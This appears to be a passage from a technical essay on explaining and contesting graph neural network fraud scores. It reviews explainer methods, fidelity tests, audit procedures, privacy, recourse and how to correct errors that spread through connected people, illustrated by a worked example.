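The largest published example is *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which scores eBay transactions. Its network has 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion links, built from seven months of selected transactions. The nodes are transactions, buyers, payment methods, email addresses and shipping addresses. To explain a score, xFraud combines GNNExplainer with a measure of how central each link is in the surrounding network.

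Rao and colleagues wanted to know whether the explanations matched expert judgement. They took 41 transactions, each with its surrounding network of about 82 links on average, and had five experts rate how important each node was to the prediction. A link's importance was the average of the ratings at its two ends. They then checked how many of an explainer's top five links were also in the experts' top five:

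| Method | Overlap with the experts' top five |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.7 percent |
| GNNExplainer | 44.5 percent |
| Edge betweenness | 46.9 percent |

Rao and colleagues read this as strong agreement between GNNExplainer and the experts, and it is much better than chance. However, edge betweenness matched the experts slightly better, even though it ignores the fraud model and only counts how many of the shortest paths through the network use a link. The agreement therefore shows that GNNExplainer picks links that experts find plausible, but it doesn't show that the fraud model relied on them. The combined explainer hardly helped, with an overlap of 45.6 percent on the 20 cases held back for testing, compared with 45.5 percent for betweenness alone.

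The experts' ratings are also an imprecise standard for judging explainers. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.53 on a scale where random ratings scored about 0. On average, about 21 links per case tied for first place, and Rao and colleagues broke the ties at random, so even a perfect explainer would have missed many of the "top five" links.

Rao and colleagues list the business unit, auditors, regulators and decision makers as users of the explanations, but not the buyer. One of their cases shows why the buyer might want one. xFraud gave a legitimate transaction a 0.972 probability of fraud, mainly because its shipping address was linked to many fraudulent transactions. The diagram showed this link, and eBay's investigators concluded that the account was not fraudulent. Such cases would be common, because Rao and colleagues estimate that two in three transactions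 sent to investigators would be legitimate, even at a setting that caught only a tenth of all fraud.

### SAGE-FIN and written explanations

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) describes SAGE-FIN, a GNN for Bitcoin wallets and transactions. Its explainer removes one link at a time from the network within four links of the flagged wallet and measures how much the model's error grows. It then keeps up to ten of the links whose removal increased the error most, provided that they form a connected diagram. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a Granger-causal explanation, after a test economists use to check whether one series of figures helps to forecast another. The method is a form of occlusion that measures changes in the model's error instead of its score, and they acknowledge that Granger causality is still based on correlation.

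In one example, the model gave a wallet a 0.84 probability of fraud. The probability was 0.891 with only the top ten links and 0.96 with only the top six. Nguyen and colleagues treat 0.891 as close enough to 0.84 to show that the ten links drove the decision. But the rise also shows that the dropped links had, on balance, lowered the probability. The method keeps only links whose removal increases the error, so when it explains a fraud flag it tends to discard the evidence against that flag, as GNNExplainer does with E.

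SAGE-FIN produces these diagrams but is less accurate than XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees. Its F1 score was 0.806 for wallets and 0.807 for transactions, compared with 0.887 and 0.920 for XGBoost. Nguyen and colleagues consider the explanations its main advantage because they help auditors investigate the group around a suspected fraud. That makes sense for an auditor who is looking for a ring, but for somebody like Ana, a better explanation doesn't make up for a less accurate decision.

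*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) warns that a static diagram of links is usually vague and open to conflicting interpretations, so recent systems add text. *ChequeMark* (2026), which covers cheque deposits by businesses, uses SHAP for its table models and a gradient-based method to find the trading partners that raised a client's score. A language model then turns the numbers into plain language for fraud officers. *FRACTION* (2026) uses a language model to search the records of a few relevant neighbours and tie each claim to a record that a reader can check. Tying claims to records is more useful for an audit, because the auditor can compare each record with the inventory of links.

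These texts are for investigators too, and an operator can't simply forward them to the person flagged. A good text for Ana's case would name her brother and mention his fraud flag. Her investigator needs to check both details, but the law may not let the operator disclose them to Ana.

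## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An investigator who reads that Ana's flag came from a shared phone can't tell whether the model relied on that link or the explainer merely picked a plausible one. The standard way to find out is to remove links and score Ana again. Researchers usually report the result as two fidelity scores:

- Fid+ is the score with all links minus the score without the explanation's links. A large value means that the model needed those links.
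- Fid− is the score with all links minus the score with only the explanation's links. A value near zero means that those links are enough to produce the score.

If the explainer names Ana's links to B, C and D, she scores 0.08 without them, so Fid+ is 0.45. With only those three links she scores 0.68, so Fid− is −0.15. Her flag disappears when the links are removed and remains when only they are kept, as it should if the explanation is right. But *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can do well on one such measure and fail another.

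### Two ways to remove a link

Suppose the explainer names only C. Deleting C's link leaves Ana with three neighbours, two of them flagged, and a score of 0.48. An auditor could instead silence the link, which keeps C as a fourth neighbour but blocks what C passes on. C then counts as unflagged, and Ana scores 0.38. Fid+ is therefore 0.05 with deletion and 0.15 with silencing. Deletion has the smaller effect because each remaining neighbour makes up a third of the average instead of a quarter, which partly offsets the loss of C's flag.

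| Ana's score | Other links deleted | Other links silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Without E | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| With only C | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Silencing E changes nothing, because E has no flag to pass on. A test that only silences links would miss the one link in Ana's favour. The last row shows opposite results for whether C alone is enough for a flag.

Deletion shows what would have happened if the operator had never linked Ana to C, which is her complaint about the phone. Silencing shows what would have happened if C had no flag, which matters if the operator flagged C by mistake. (In a graph neural network, silencing blocks everything C passes on, so it matches that second question only roughly.)

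*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) proves that the two removals give identical results if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a zero must not change the combined value, and the weight on each remaining link must not depend on which other links exist. A network that simply adds up its neighbours' data meets both. Averaging fails the first, because a zero still counts as one of the values averaged. Two common designs, GCN and GATv2, fail the second. GCN weights each link by how many links its two ends have, and GATv2 uses attention weights that must add up to 1.

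Explainers also remove links in order to rank them, either by deleting or by silencing them, just as the later test does. To measure the effect of this choice, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient for each link as the links' weights rise from 0 to 1. One version deleted links and the other silenced them. The researchers then removed the top-ranked 10 to 50 percent of links, once by deleting and once by silencing, and measured how far the model's output fell. They used nine data sets, mostly molecules and artificial networks, and trained 40 models for each combination of data set and network design.

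- In all nine combinations that used the adding design, the two removals agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts.
- In nine of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2, each ranking did better under the removal it was built with.
- In the other two, the silencing version did better on average under both.

An operator could therefore raise its explainer's fidelity score just by testing it with the kind of removal that the explainer already uses.

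GNNExplainer's usual software silences links rather than deleting them. When Di Mauro and colleagues tested its rankings with both methods, the scores differed measurably in seven of the 11 combinations, sometimes favouring silencing and sometimes deletion. The results also depended on whether they measured the model's raw output or the probability, and whether they removed a link in one direction or both.

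The models in these experiments classify whole networks, such as molecules, so the size of the effect on scores for people is unknown. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either removal is the correct one. They recommend stating which one a test used, and running both if the question being tested doesn't determine which to use.

### How explainers compare

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare eight explainers. Several of the researchers work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their software is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rerun the comparison. Their main measures don't require anyone to know the right explanation:

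- Stability compares the weights that an explainer gives to the same case in two runs, where 1 means identical.
- Effective compactness counts how many links an auditor must delete, in the explainer's order, before the decision changes. The count stops at 100.
- Pertinence compares deletion in the explainer's order with deletion in random order. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more, and a random ranking should get about 0.5.

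These versions are for links, but Nerini and colleagues also calculate all three for columns of data by replacing values instead of deleting links. The table shows results for classifying nodes, the type of task that produced Ana's flag. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value, and GraphMask learns which messages between nodes are unnecessary.

| Explainer | Pertinence, links | Pertinence, columns | Links deleted before the decision changes | Stability, links |
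|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 43 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61 | 0.86 |

GNNExplainer was good at picking out columns but little better than chance at picking out links, which Ana needs to dispute. Nerini and colleagues recommend input × gradient as the default because it does nearly as well as integrated gradients and is much faster. They attribute the gradient methods' advantage to their access to the model's internal weights, but that can't be the only reason, because GNNExplainer also uses gradients to adjust its mask. Part of the gap may come from the test, which deletes links, whereas the usual GNNExplainer silences them.

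Pertinence can also make a correct explanation look bad. An explainer that ranks B first for Ana is right, since deleting B's link removes her flag. Three times in four, a random order starts with B, C or D and does equally well. The measure counts these ties as failures, so the explainer wins only when the random order starts with E, which gives it a pertinence of 0.25. No ranking of Ana's links could score higher. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties lower the figure, but their guidelines still generally reject anything below 0.5. Counting each tie as half a win would give 0.625.

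GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 is compatible with Di Mauro and colleagues' finding that its reruns often produced weakly correlated rankings, because small changes in weights can reorder the links. Suppose one run gives B, C and D weights of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, and the next gives 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Stability is 0.99, but the top link has changed from C to D.

### When the data lose the direction of links

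Many network designs require two-way links, so the software adds a reverse link to every one-way link before training. With payments, this hides the difference between a scam victim, who sends money to the fraudster, and an accomplice, who receives money from the fraudster.

Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested the effect of ignoring link direction, using artificial networks in which direction mattered. They used the AUC to measure how well explainers ranked the important links above the others. Keeping the direction raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 on one network, and PGExplainer's from 0.778 to 0.905. On four networks where direction didn't matter, the AUC changed by at most 0.025. They also retrained the model on the directed data, so some of the gain may come from a better model.

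Anyone comparing fidelity scores between papers should check the formulas, because the same name can refer to different measures. Sun and colleagues use Fid+ for the comparison between the whole network and the explanation alone, which most others call Fid−.

### Explanations that change or mislead

Records about people change all the time, and an explanation that depends on trivial details is a poor basis for a dispute. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, studied an attacker who changes two links outside the explanation without changing the model's decision. Even with an earlier defence in place, the attack changed 48 to 84 percent of the links in the explanation, depending on the data set.

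Li and colleagues' own method reduced this to between 0 and 7 percent. It builds 70 altered versions of the network, explains each one and combines the results by vote to decide which links matter. Changing one link can affect only one version, so two changes can alter at most two of the 70 votes. The method needs 70 times as much computation. When there was no attack, it also made explanations less accurate on all five data sets, which were again molecules and artificial networks. With PGExplainer, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 16 percentage points.

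A model designed to explain its own decisions can still give a misleading explanation. Typically, one part of such a model selects a piece of the network and another part decides from that piece. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several of these designs can be perfectly accurate even when the selected piece has nothing to do with the real basis of the decision. This is possible because the selecting part sees the whole network and can encode the decision in its choice of piece. The problem can arise in ordinary training, or a provider can cause it deliberately, for example to hide the use of a protected attribute. Accuracy barely drops, so checking it won't reveal the problem.

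A sensible-looking explanation may not match the model. Azzolin and colleagues produced models whose explanations closely matched what people expected but left out some of the data the models relied on.

The researchers then checked whether fidelity tests would reject explanations they knew to be false. On a set of molecules, Fid+ rejected only 4 to 5 percent of the false explanations, and Fid− rejected 21 to 70 percent, depending on the model. A new test, EST, keeps the links in the explanation, adds back different portions of the other links, and rejects the explanation if any of these combinations changes the decision. It rejected 94 to 97 percent of the false explanations on the molecules and at least 48 percent on every other data set.

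Ana's case shows why this test is stricter. If the auditor keeps only C and deletes everything else, she scores 0.68 and is still flagged, so C appears to be enough. Adding back only E lowers her score to 0.38 and removes the flag, so C fails EST. B, C and D together pass because adding E leaves her at 0.53, still flagged.

EST can reject explanations that match the model, since a partial network may look unlike anything in the training data. It also can't detect unnecessary links in an explanation. One model in the experiments never failed the test because it returned the entire network as its explanation, so an auditor should limit how many links an explanation may contain.

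### Tests against a planted answer

Researchers often test explainers on artificial networks in which they have planted the right answer. In a common version, they attach small "house" shapes, each made of five linked nodes, to a random network. The model learns to recognise nodes in the houses, and the explainer gets a perfect score if it returns the house.

But the model may have learned something else. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that a triangle or square within the house was enough for the right prediction in nearly all cases. If the model used only the triangle, an explainer that correctly reported this would score lower. *BAGEL* (2022) also warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the planted answer. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

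The same could happen with fraud data. Suppose an auditor creates artificial customers among whom shared devices signal fraud, and the fraudsters also have more links than others. The model might then flag anyone with many links. An explainer that identified shared devices as the reason would get a perfect score despite being wrong about the model.

Defenders of planted answers have several replies. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest shape that produces a particular model's prediction and treating it as the right answer. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that, on three data sets, scores based on removing links correlated strongly with scores based on known answers. The paper uses this correlation to support removal tests, but the correlation also suggests that the known answers on those data sets weren't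 far from what the models used.

Testing on artificial data where the right explanation is known can also uncover problems that an operator's own data would hide. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested eight explainers on artificial data in which the right explanation depended on a protected attribute. Most still gave similar explanations after the researchers changed that attribute. An auditor who relied on such an explainer to rule out discrimination could miss it.

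Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object to removal tests more broadly, because an explanation can match the model without identifying what really causes an outcome. In an experiment covering 11,200 models, they trained models to ignore whatever an explanation left out, then measured whether this improved predictions on unfamiliar data. Explanations planted in the data or marked by experts improved accuracy by up to about 10 percent with one network design. On a set of molecules, explanations generated by explainer methods helped much less, and input × gradient, one of the best methods in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, made predictions worse in two of four tests.

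Zhang and colleagues' measure also has weaknesses. They report the best of several results for each test, and with another network design, even the expert-marked answers made predictions worse in two cases. The measure is also designed for a different question from Ana's. A chemist wants to know which part of a molecule actually makes it toxic, whereas Ana needs to know what the model used, even if it was a bad reason, because she would want to dispute a bad reason.

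The safest planted answer for an audit is one built into the model. With Ana's rule, for example, simple arithmetic shows that her flag depends on B, C and D, so no one has to guess what the model learned.

### A procedure for auditors

The auditor needs access to the model and the explainer, and a copy of the data to alter. The pass marks have to be written down before anyone sees a result, because an operator free to choose afterwards could report the most flattering fidelity score. Two kinds of removal, three ways of measuring the output and two ways of counting a two-way link give at least 12 possible scores. The pass marks below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

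1. Define the test. Draw at least 200 flagged people at random, which is the lower end of the range that Nerini and colleagues recommend before live use. Set a maximum number of links per explanation, and state whether the main question is about a false link (deletion) or a mistaken flag (silencing).
2. Try a known rule. Run the explainer on simple formulas like Ana's. It passes if it names every link that the flag depends on and no others.
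3. Repeat the runs. Explain each person 30 times from new random starting points. The explainer passes if at least 27 runs name the same links for 95 percent of people.
4. Scramble the model. Replace the trained weights with random ones and explain the same people again. If the explainer still names the same links for most of them, it is describing the shape of the network and fails. Edge betweenness, the method in eBay's tests that ignores the model, would fail this check.
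5. Remove links both ways. Delete the named links, then silence them instead, and compare each result with removing the same number of random links. The named links should lower the score more in at least 90 percent of cases, with ties counted as half. Then run EST, and change a few links that don't affect the score to see whether the explanation stays the same.
6. Plant wrong links. Add false links to flagged strangers until there are 200 people whose flags appear with the false link and vanish without it. Ana is such a case, because she scores 0.48 without C and 0.53 with C. The explainer passes if it names the false link for at least 190 of them. One that really finds only 90 percent of such links would pass about one time in 100. The auditor should also plant links that can't affect the score, such as one three steps away from a person in a two-layer network, and fail an explainer that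 names them.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) includes three reference rankings that auditors can use to check a fidelity test: the known answer, a random order and the known answer reversed. If the test doesn't put these in the right order on a known rule, the auditor should repair it before using it to judge an explainer.

If an explainer fails steps 2 to 6, the operator shouldn't use it to give people reasons for their scores, since EU law requires an account of the procedure actually applied to their data. The operator could switch to another explainer or to a model whose score is the sum of its parts. After the operator retrains the model, the auditor has to repeat steps 3 to 6, because an explainer that matched the old model may not match the new one.

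## Turning an explanation into grounds for appeal

An explainer that matches the model can identify the links behind Ana's flag, but to appeal she has to show that something about them is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses of an explanation. One is recourse, a change the person can make to get a better decision next time, such as earning more before applying again. The other is contesting the decision, which means showing that it may have been a mistake when the operator made it. Huang and Grote think a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review, though not to overturn the decision. In Ana's case, a receipt for the phone would start a review, and running the model without her link to C, which gives 0.48, would settle it.

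### Six grounds

| Ground | What Ana needs to see | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person: the operator has mixed up two people | The identifying details on the merged record, and the matching rule | The inventory of links |
| The link never existed | The type of link, its source and its dates | The inventory, then a rerun without the link to show whether it mattered |
| The link is out of date | The dates on both sides of the link | The same |
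| A neighbour's flag is a mistake | That the flag counted, who set it and why | The record of the flag, then a rerun with the flag cleared |
| The link is irrelevant | The type of link and how much it added | A rerun without any links of that type, Shapley values, or a model whose parts add up |
| Her own data are wrong | The values in her own file | A copy of the file, then a rerun with the correction |

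Most of what Ana needs comes from records. Reruns and explainers show which records to check first, but CF-GNNExplainer can't help with a mistaken flag because it only removes links.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about ordinary data errors. In their example, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income, but the figures on file are wrong. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to ask Aisha whether its figures are right.

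Seeing the record doesn't guarantee a correction, especially in disputes over identity. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5778324*, a British complaint about the credit agency Equifax, concerns a Mr T, who said he had never lived at an address linked to his credit file. The investigator pointed out that the person recorded there had the same first name, surname and date of birth, and said he couldn't ask Equifax to remove the link without authorisation from the firm that had created it. A shared name and birth date are weak evidence because they may be what caused the false match. Mr T would need evidence that he and the person recorded there are different people, such as a tenancy agreement for another address covering the same dates.

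A person can also appeal on the ground of irrelevance when a link is accurate and usually informative but misleading in their case. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, since vegan diets often lack iron. He has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. Ana could likewise show that she hasn't spoken to her brother for ten years, but only if she knows that the model counted the family tie.

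### When a true explanation names the wrong record

Removing any one of Ana's links to B, C or D clears her, so the operator can truthfully tell her that she would not have been flagged without the link to B. If B really is her housemate, she finds nothing to dispute and gives up, although the error is in the link to C. An operator that chose one of the three links at random would name C only a third of the time.

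An operator that wants to avoid appeals could also choose B deliberately. Huang and Grote call this risk "explanation hacking". They argue that a person should be able to rely on any change that would have altered the decision, even if it isn't the smallest. They also propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system. That help matters because someone like Ana may not realise that selling a phone could affect a fraud score.

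For a network score, the operator can do part of this work itself by removing each link alone, then each pair of links, and listing the removals that change the result. For a person with 30 links, this requires 30 + 435 = 465 reruns, which takes little compute for most models.

Some errors still wouldn't appear on the list. If E also had a flag, deleting C's false link wouldn't change Ana's score, but the link could affect a later score once another neighbour's flag was gone. The operator should therefore correct any proven error, even if that doesn't change the current score.

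### Recourse when the score depends on neighbours

Ana can do little to improve her own score. To be cleared now, she would have to lower her own risk from 0.2 to below 0.125. If all four neighbours had flags, the neighbour term alone would be 0.6, so no change to her own data would clear her.

Research on recourse has started to sort data by who can change them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) divides the columns of a credit data set into three types. Age and number of dependants are fixed. A person can directly change their income and number of credit lines. The debt ratio and the count of late payments change only as a result of something else. A neighbour's flag is harder still, because it can change but Ana can do nothing to make it change.

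Methods for networks often ignore this distinction. To explain one person's result, *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) alters the entire network, including everybody else's data. *ATEX-CF* gives the example of a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model rejects because she has three connections and the rule requires more than three. Deleting links can't help her, so the method suggests a plausible new one. Alice could follow this advice, but one more acquaintance is hardly evidence that she will repay. (Some graph research uses the word differently. For Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, a recourse is an edit to a whole network, such as a molecule.)

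*Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (Tian and Srivastava, 2026) presents G2I, the most detailed recent attempt to find usable changes, which was designed for public health. G2I tries each permitted change to a person's data, links or neighbours, keeps the one that lowers the predicted risk most, and repeats until the risk is no more than 0.5 or it reaches a limit. It then turns any change to the neighbourhood into a condition on the neighbours' average. For Ana, clearing one neighbour's flag is the best single change and lowers her score by 0.15, so G2I would report that at most half of her neighbours should have flags. This wording doesn't reveal who has a flag, but it leaves her without a record to check.

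Tian and Srivastava tested G2I on a model of suicide risk among 241 soldiers, with 258 links for social support and advice. The model classified 51 of them as at risk. When any column could change, altering the recorded race alone reversed the prediction for 30 of the 51. When the researchers barred changes to race, gender, age and similar columns, eight rules still reversed all 51 predictions. A plan to stay in the army until retirement reversed the prediction for 22 soldiers, and being satisfied instead of dissatisfied did so for another 13. Other rules required marriage, a depression score of zero or different peers.

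A soldier can change a career plan but can't decide to stop being depressed, and only the army can reassign someone to a unit with different peers. The suggestions also conflict, since one rule requires a satisfied soldier to become dissatisfied. Tian and Srivastava warn that perhaps none of the relationships are causal, and they offer the rules as hypotheses for designers of support programmes to test. A second data set, on 131 homeless young people, had no links between individuals, only summaries of each person's contacts. The rules for that data set covered 79 percent of those the model classed as at risk.

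For an appeal, a search that can change any column is more useful. *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) reports that GNNExplainer picked out race in bail data and gender in German credit data. Changing only that column altered the prediction in 2,947 bail cases and 61 credit cases. The paper treats this as a defect because nobody can act on advice to change their race. But Huang and Grote point out that the changes useful for contesting a decision are mostly ones a person can't make, because the columns a decision-maker isn't allowed to use tend to be fixed. An operator should therefore run the search twice, once with fixed columns to look for discrimination and once without them to look for advice.

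*Finding Counterfactual Evidences* instead finds a real person in the data who resembles the one scored but got the opposite result. That comparison could be strong evidence of unequal treatment, but disclosing it would expose the other person's file.

Even achievable advice can fail when places are limited. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) shows that the best advice for each person individually may stop working when many people follow it. An operator that always investigates its 1,000 highest scores has the same problem, because each person who gets off the list is replaced by the next highest scorer.

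### What an explanation reveals about the neighbours

An explanation that mentions Ana's tie to D reveals that her brother has a flag. Letting her ask the model questions does the same, because her score would fall without D and rise without E, so one answer about either person shows whether that person has a flag. Huang and Grote accept that questions to the model carry privacy risks and propose limiting their number, but with a rule as simple as Ana's, even a limit of one question would not prevent this.

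Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, describe a way to release counterfactual explanations with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Their method uses differential privacy, which adds chance to a result so that nobody can infer much about any one record from it. The guarantee is that

P(explanation | network) ≤ e^ε × P(explanation | same network with one link added or removed)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, because the explanation then depends less on any single link. The method works in three steps:

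1. It draws up a list of possible changes without looking at the private links. The candidates are links in a public, older or partial copy of the network, and columns of the person's own data.
2. It gives each change a value u between 0 and 1 by testing it on the real network. Changes that alter the model's result get at least 0.7, with a bonus for being small and for removing links that exist. Changes that don't alter the result get 0.
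3. It picks one change at random, with a probability proportional to e^(εu/2).

With ε = 8, a change that alters the result by removing one real link has a value of 0.96, so the method is about 47 times as likely to pick it as any one change that leaves the result the same. But the list can contain hundreds of changes that leave the result the same. If only one change in a hundred altered the result, the method would pick it about a third of the time.

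Yao and Zhao tested the method on two networks of research papers linked by citations, Cora and CiteSeer. The table shows how often the released explanation changed the model's result. The protected rows use ε = 8.

| Papers explained | Links treated as public | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the boundary between two classes | No privacy protection | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Close to the boundary | 70 percent | 61 percent | 53 percent |
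| Close to the boundary | Half | 48 percent | 35 percent |
| Chosen at random | 70 percent | 21 percent | 22 percent |
| Chosen at random | Half | 14 percent | 14 percent |

Most of the loss comes from the short public list rather than the random choice. With half the links public, even the best change on the list would have worked for only 50 percent of the papers near the boundary in Cora and 37 percent in CiteSeer.

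The protection is hard to judge from ε alone. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows one link to make an explanation almost 3,000 times as likely, but the largest ratio in Yao and Zhao's tests was 35. Their best attack on the explanations did no better than chance, on average, at detecting a link. With half the links public, lowering ε to 1 makes the guarantee much stronger but reduces the share of explanations near the boundary that work to 33 percent on Cora and 20 percent on CiteSeer. The values of ε also add up across questions, so answering five at ε = 8 gives only the guarantee for ε = 40.

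Simpler methods did worse in other ways. Adding noise to the network before explaining it changed the model's result for 60 percent of the Cora papers near the boundary. Blurring finished explanations kept them all working, but the true ε on Cora was between 573 and 753, compared with a nominal 7.2.

The method isn't suitable for Ana's appeal. It would often give her a reason unrelated to her flag, and EU law requires an account of the procedure actually applied to her data. A benefit agency would rarely have a public list of who shares a device with whom. The method also protects only the existence of links and treats everything else about a person as public, so it wouldn't protect D's flag, the one fact about her brother that Ana doesn't already know.

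### Three ways to tell Ana enough

The operator could name only the types of link that counted against Ana, which would protect C but not D, because D is her only brother in the data. It would be better to list every link the operator holds, with its type and dates, whether or not it raised her score. She could then report that she sold the phone and that nobody else lives at her address, without learning who has a flag. The list would have to omit the share of flagged neighbours, because she could infer from 0.75 that three of the four have flags, and a share of 1 would expose all of them. But she argues that the 0.75 belongs in the explanation, so an authority might have to decide.

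British credit files already work partly in this way. According to TransUnion's *Financial Connections*, a financial connection requires a joint loan, mortgage or bank account, and living with someone isn't enough. Someone whose finances are no longer joined to another person's can ask for a "disassociation". TrustOnline's *What is a notice of disassociation?* explains that the credit agency checks that the tie has ended and removes it, after which lenders ignore the other person's credit rating. The applicant doesn't need to know whether that rating was bad. But *Your safety*, a guide by the charity Surviving Economic Abuse, says that the two people must have no open joint accounts other than a mortgage, and that the applicant must apply to all three agencies.

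A list of links can't help Ana if the error is in a neighbour's flag. To appeal on this ground, she needs an independent reviewer who can see the flags, check who set them and rerun the model, much as the court or data protection authority weighs secret information under the GDPR. The reviewer doesn't know what Ana knows, such as when she sold the phone, so they should ask her about all four links, including E, to avoid revealing which ones counted.

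The operator could also notify the neighbour, D, who is best placed to say that he isn't the convicted fraudster whose record the operator merged with his. But a notice would alert him if the suspicion were correct, and money-laundering law may forbid sending one. If he were a violent former partner, a notice that mentioned Ana could put her in danger. A notice should therefore concern only the neighbour's own flag and wait until any investigation is over. In most cases, the operator should first give Ana the full list of links, then have a reviewer check the result if she still disputes it.

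Ana also needs a way to have a human read her side. People in the UK can add a short statement, called a notice of correction, to their credit file. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6141836*, Miss M objected that this was useless because lenders' decisions are often automatic. The ombudsman replied that such a notice often requires the lender to review the application manually. Operators of fraud models could also require a manual review when someone adds a statement.

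### Whether detail helps fraudsters

Operators object that the more people know about a score, the more easily they can cheat it. The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that recorded how people used their phones, and paid them if the app classed them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average, compared with about 8 percent for models designed to account for cheating.

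Disclosure therefore does make a model easier to game, but an operator can reduce the problem by choosing inputs that are hard to fake. Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and simple patterns easier than complex ones. The experiment doesn't show how organised fraudsters would behave, since they have more at stake and can share what they learn. It also tested disclosure of a rule, which is more than Ana needs to dispute a link.

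Secrecy also harms people. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) uses data from the lending site Prosper to model borrowers who have to guess a secret rule from what happened to their friends. One borrower would have been approved on her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her friends had been refused, and she lost the loan. Another had few connections and wrongly concluded that approval was impossible. In a separate model, *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that combining recourse with checks for cheating can lead people to improve instead of cheating, though some people who already deserved approval still lose out.

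Some details in an explanation help fraudsters more than others. The login dates on Ana's old phone help little, because nobody can alter past logins. The way the operator recognises a device is more useful to them, because a fraud ring could reset its phones, so only the reviewer should see it. Thresholds and suggested new links carry the most risk. *ATEX-CF* borrows its search method from attacks on graph models, because both look for the smallest change that alters a result.

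Ana's rule has this weakness. A fraudster with the same four neighbours could send one euro to a second account with a clean record, which would lower the score from 0.53 to 0.44 and remove the flag. Keeping the rule secret would protect the operator only until somebody guessed it. The operator could stop counting outgoing payments in anyone's favour, but without E, Ana's score would rise to 0.68. Counting only payments that a person receives from accounts with clean records would be harder to exploit, because the fraudster would need someone else's help.

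## Correcting an error that has spread to connected people

Suppose C appeals and wins because investigators had flagged the wrong person. That lowers Ana's score from 0.53 to 0.38, but only if the operator runs the model on her again. Until then, the operator's records still show 0.53 and a flag. Ana can't ask for the rerun because she has never heard of C, and C doesn't know the flag affected anyone else.

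By then the error may have travelled further. Suppose E also has an own risk of 0.2 and four neighbours: Ana and three strangers to her, two of whom investigators have flagged. If the operator lets flags set by the model count against neighbours, each run can pass the error along:

| Stage | Ana's flagged neighbours | Ana's score | E's flagged neighbours | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 of 4 | 0.53 | 2 of 4 | 0.38 |
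| Second run, after Ana's flag | 3 of 4 | 0.53 | 3 of 4 | 0.53 |
| Third run, after E's flag | 4 of 4 | 0.68 | 3 of 4 | 0.53 |
| C cleared, all other flags kept | 3 of 4 | 0.53 | 3 of 4 | 0.53 |
| C cleared, only investigators' flags kept | 2 of 4 | 0.38 | 2 of 4 | 0.38 |

Clearing C and running the model again isn't enough, because Ana's and E's flags now keep each other in place. The operator has to remove every flag that only the model set, then rerun the model from the flags that investigators confirmed. It could have avoided the problem by never counting the model's own flags against neighbours.

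### The steps of a correction

1. Correct the record at its source. If the operator changes only its own copy, the next import from the register brings the error back. If it merged Ana's brother with a convicted fraudster, it also has to store an instruction not to merge them again. The flag then moves to the right man and raises his neighbours' scores, so the operator should investigate those neighbours before penalising anyone.
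2. Find everyone whose score used the record. Under a rule like Ana's, these are the person's direct neighbours, then the neighbours of anyone whose flag changes. Graph neural networks and spreading scores reach further, so for them it is simplest to score the whole network with and without the record and list the people who cross the threshold. The search has to cover past runs too, because someone who has since dropped below the threshold may still be paying a penalty.
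3. Rescore those people, starting from confirmed flags. The model version in use at the time shows whether the old decision would have been different, and the current version shows whether a flag should stand today.
4. Reverse the penalties. The operator has to resume payments, refund money with interest, close investigations and unblock accounts. If it passed the flag to other organisations, EU data protection law generally requires it to tell them about the correction.
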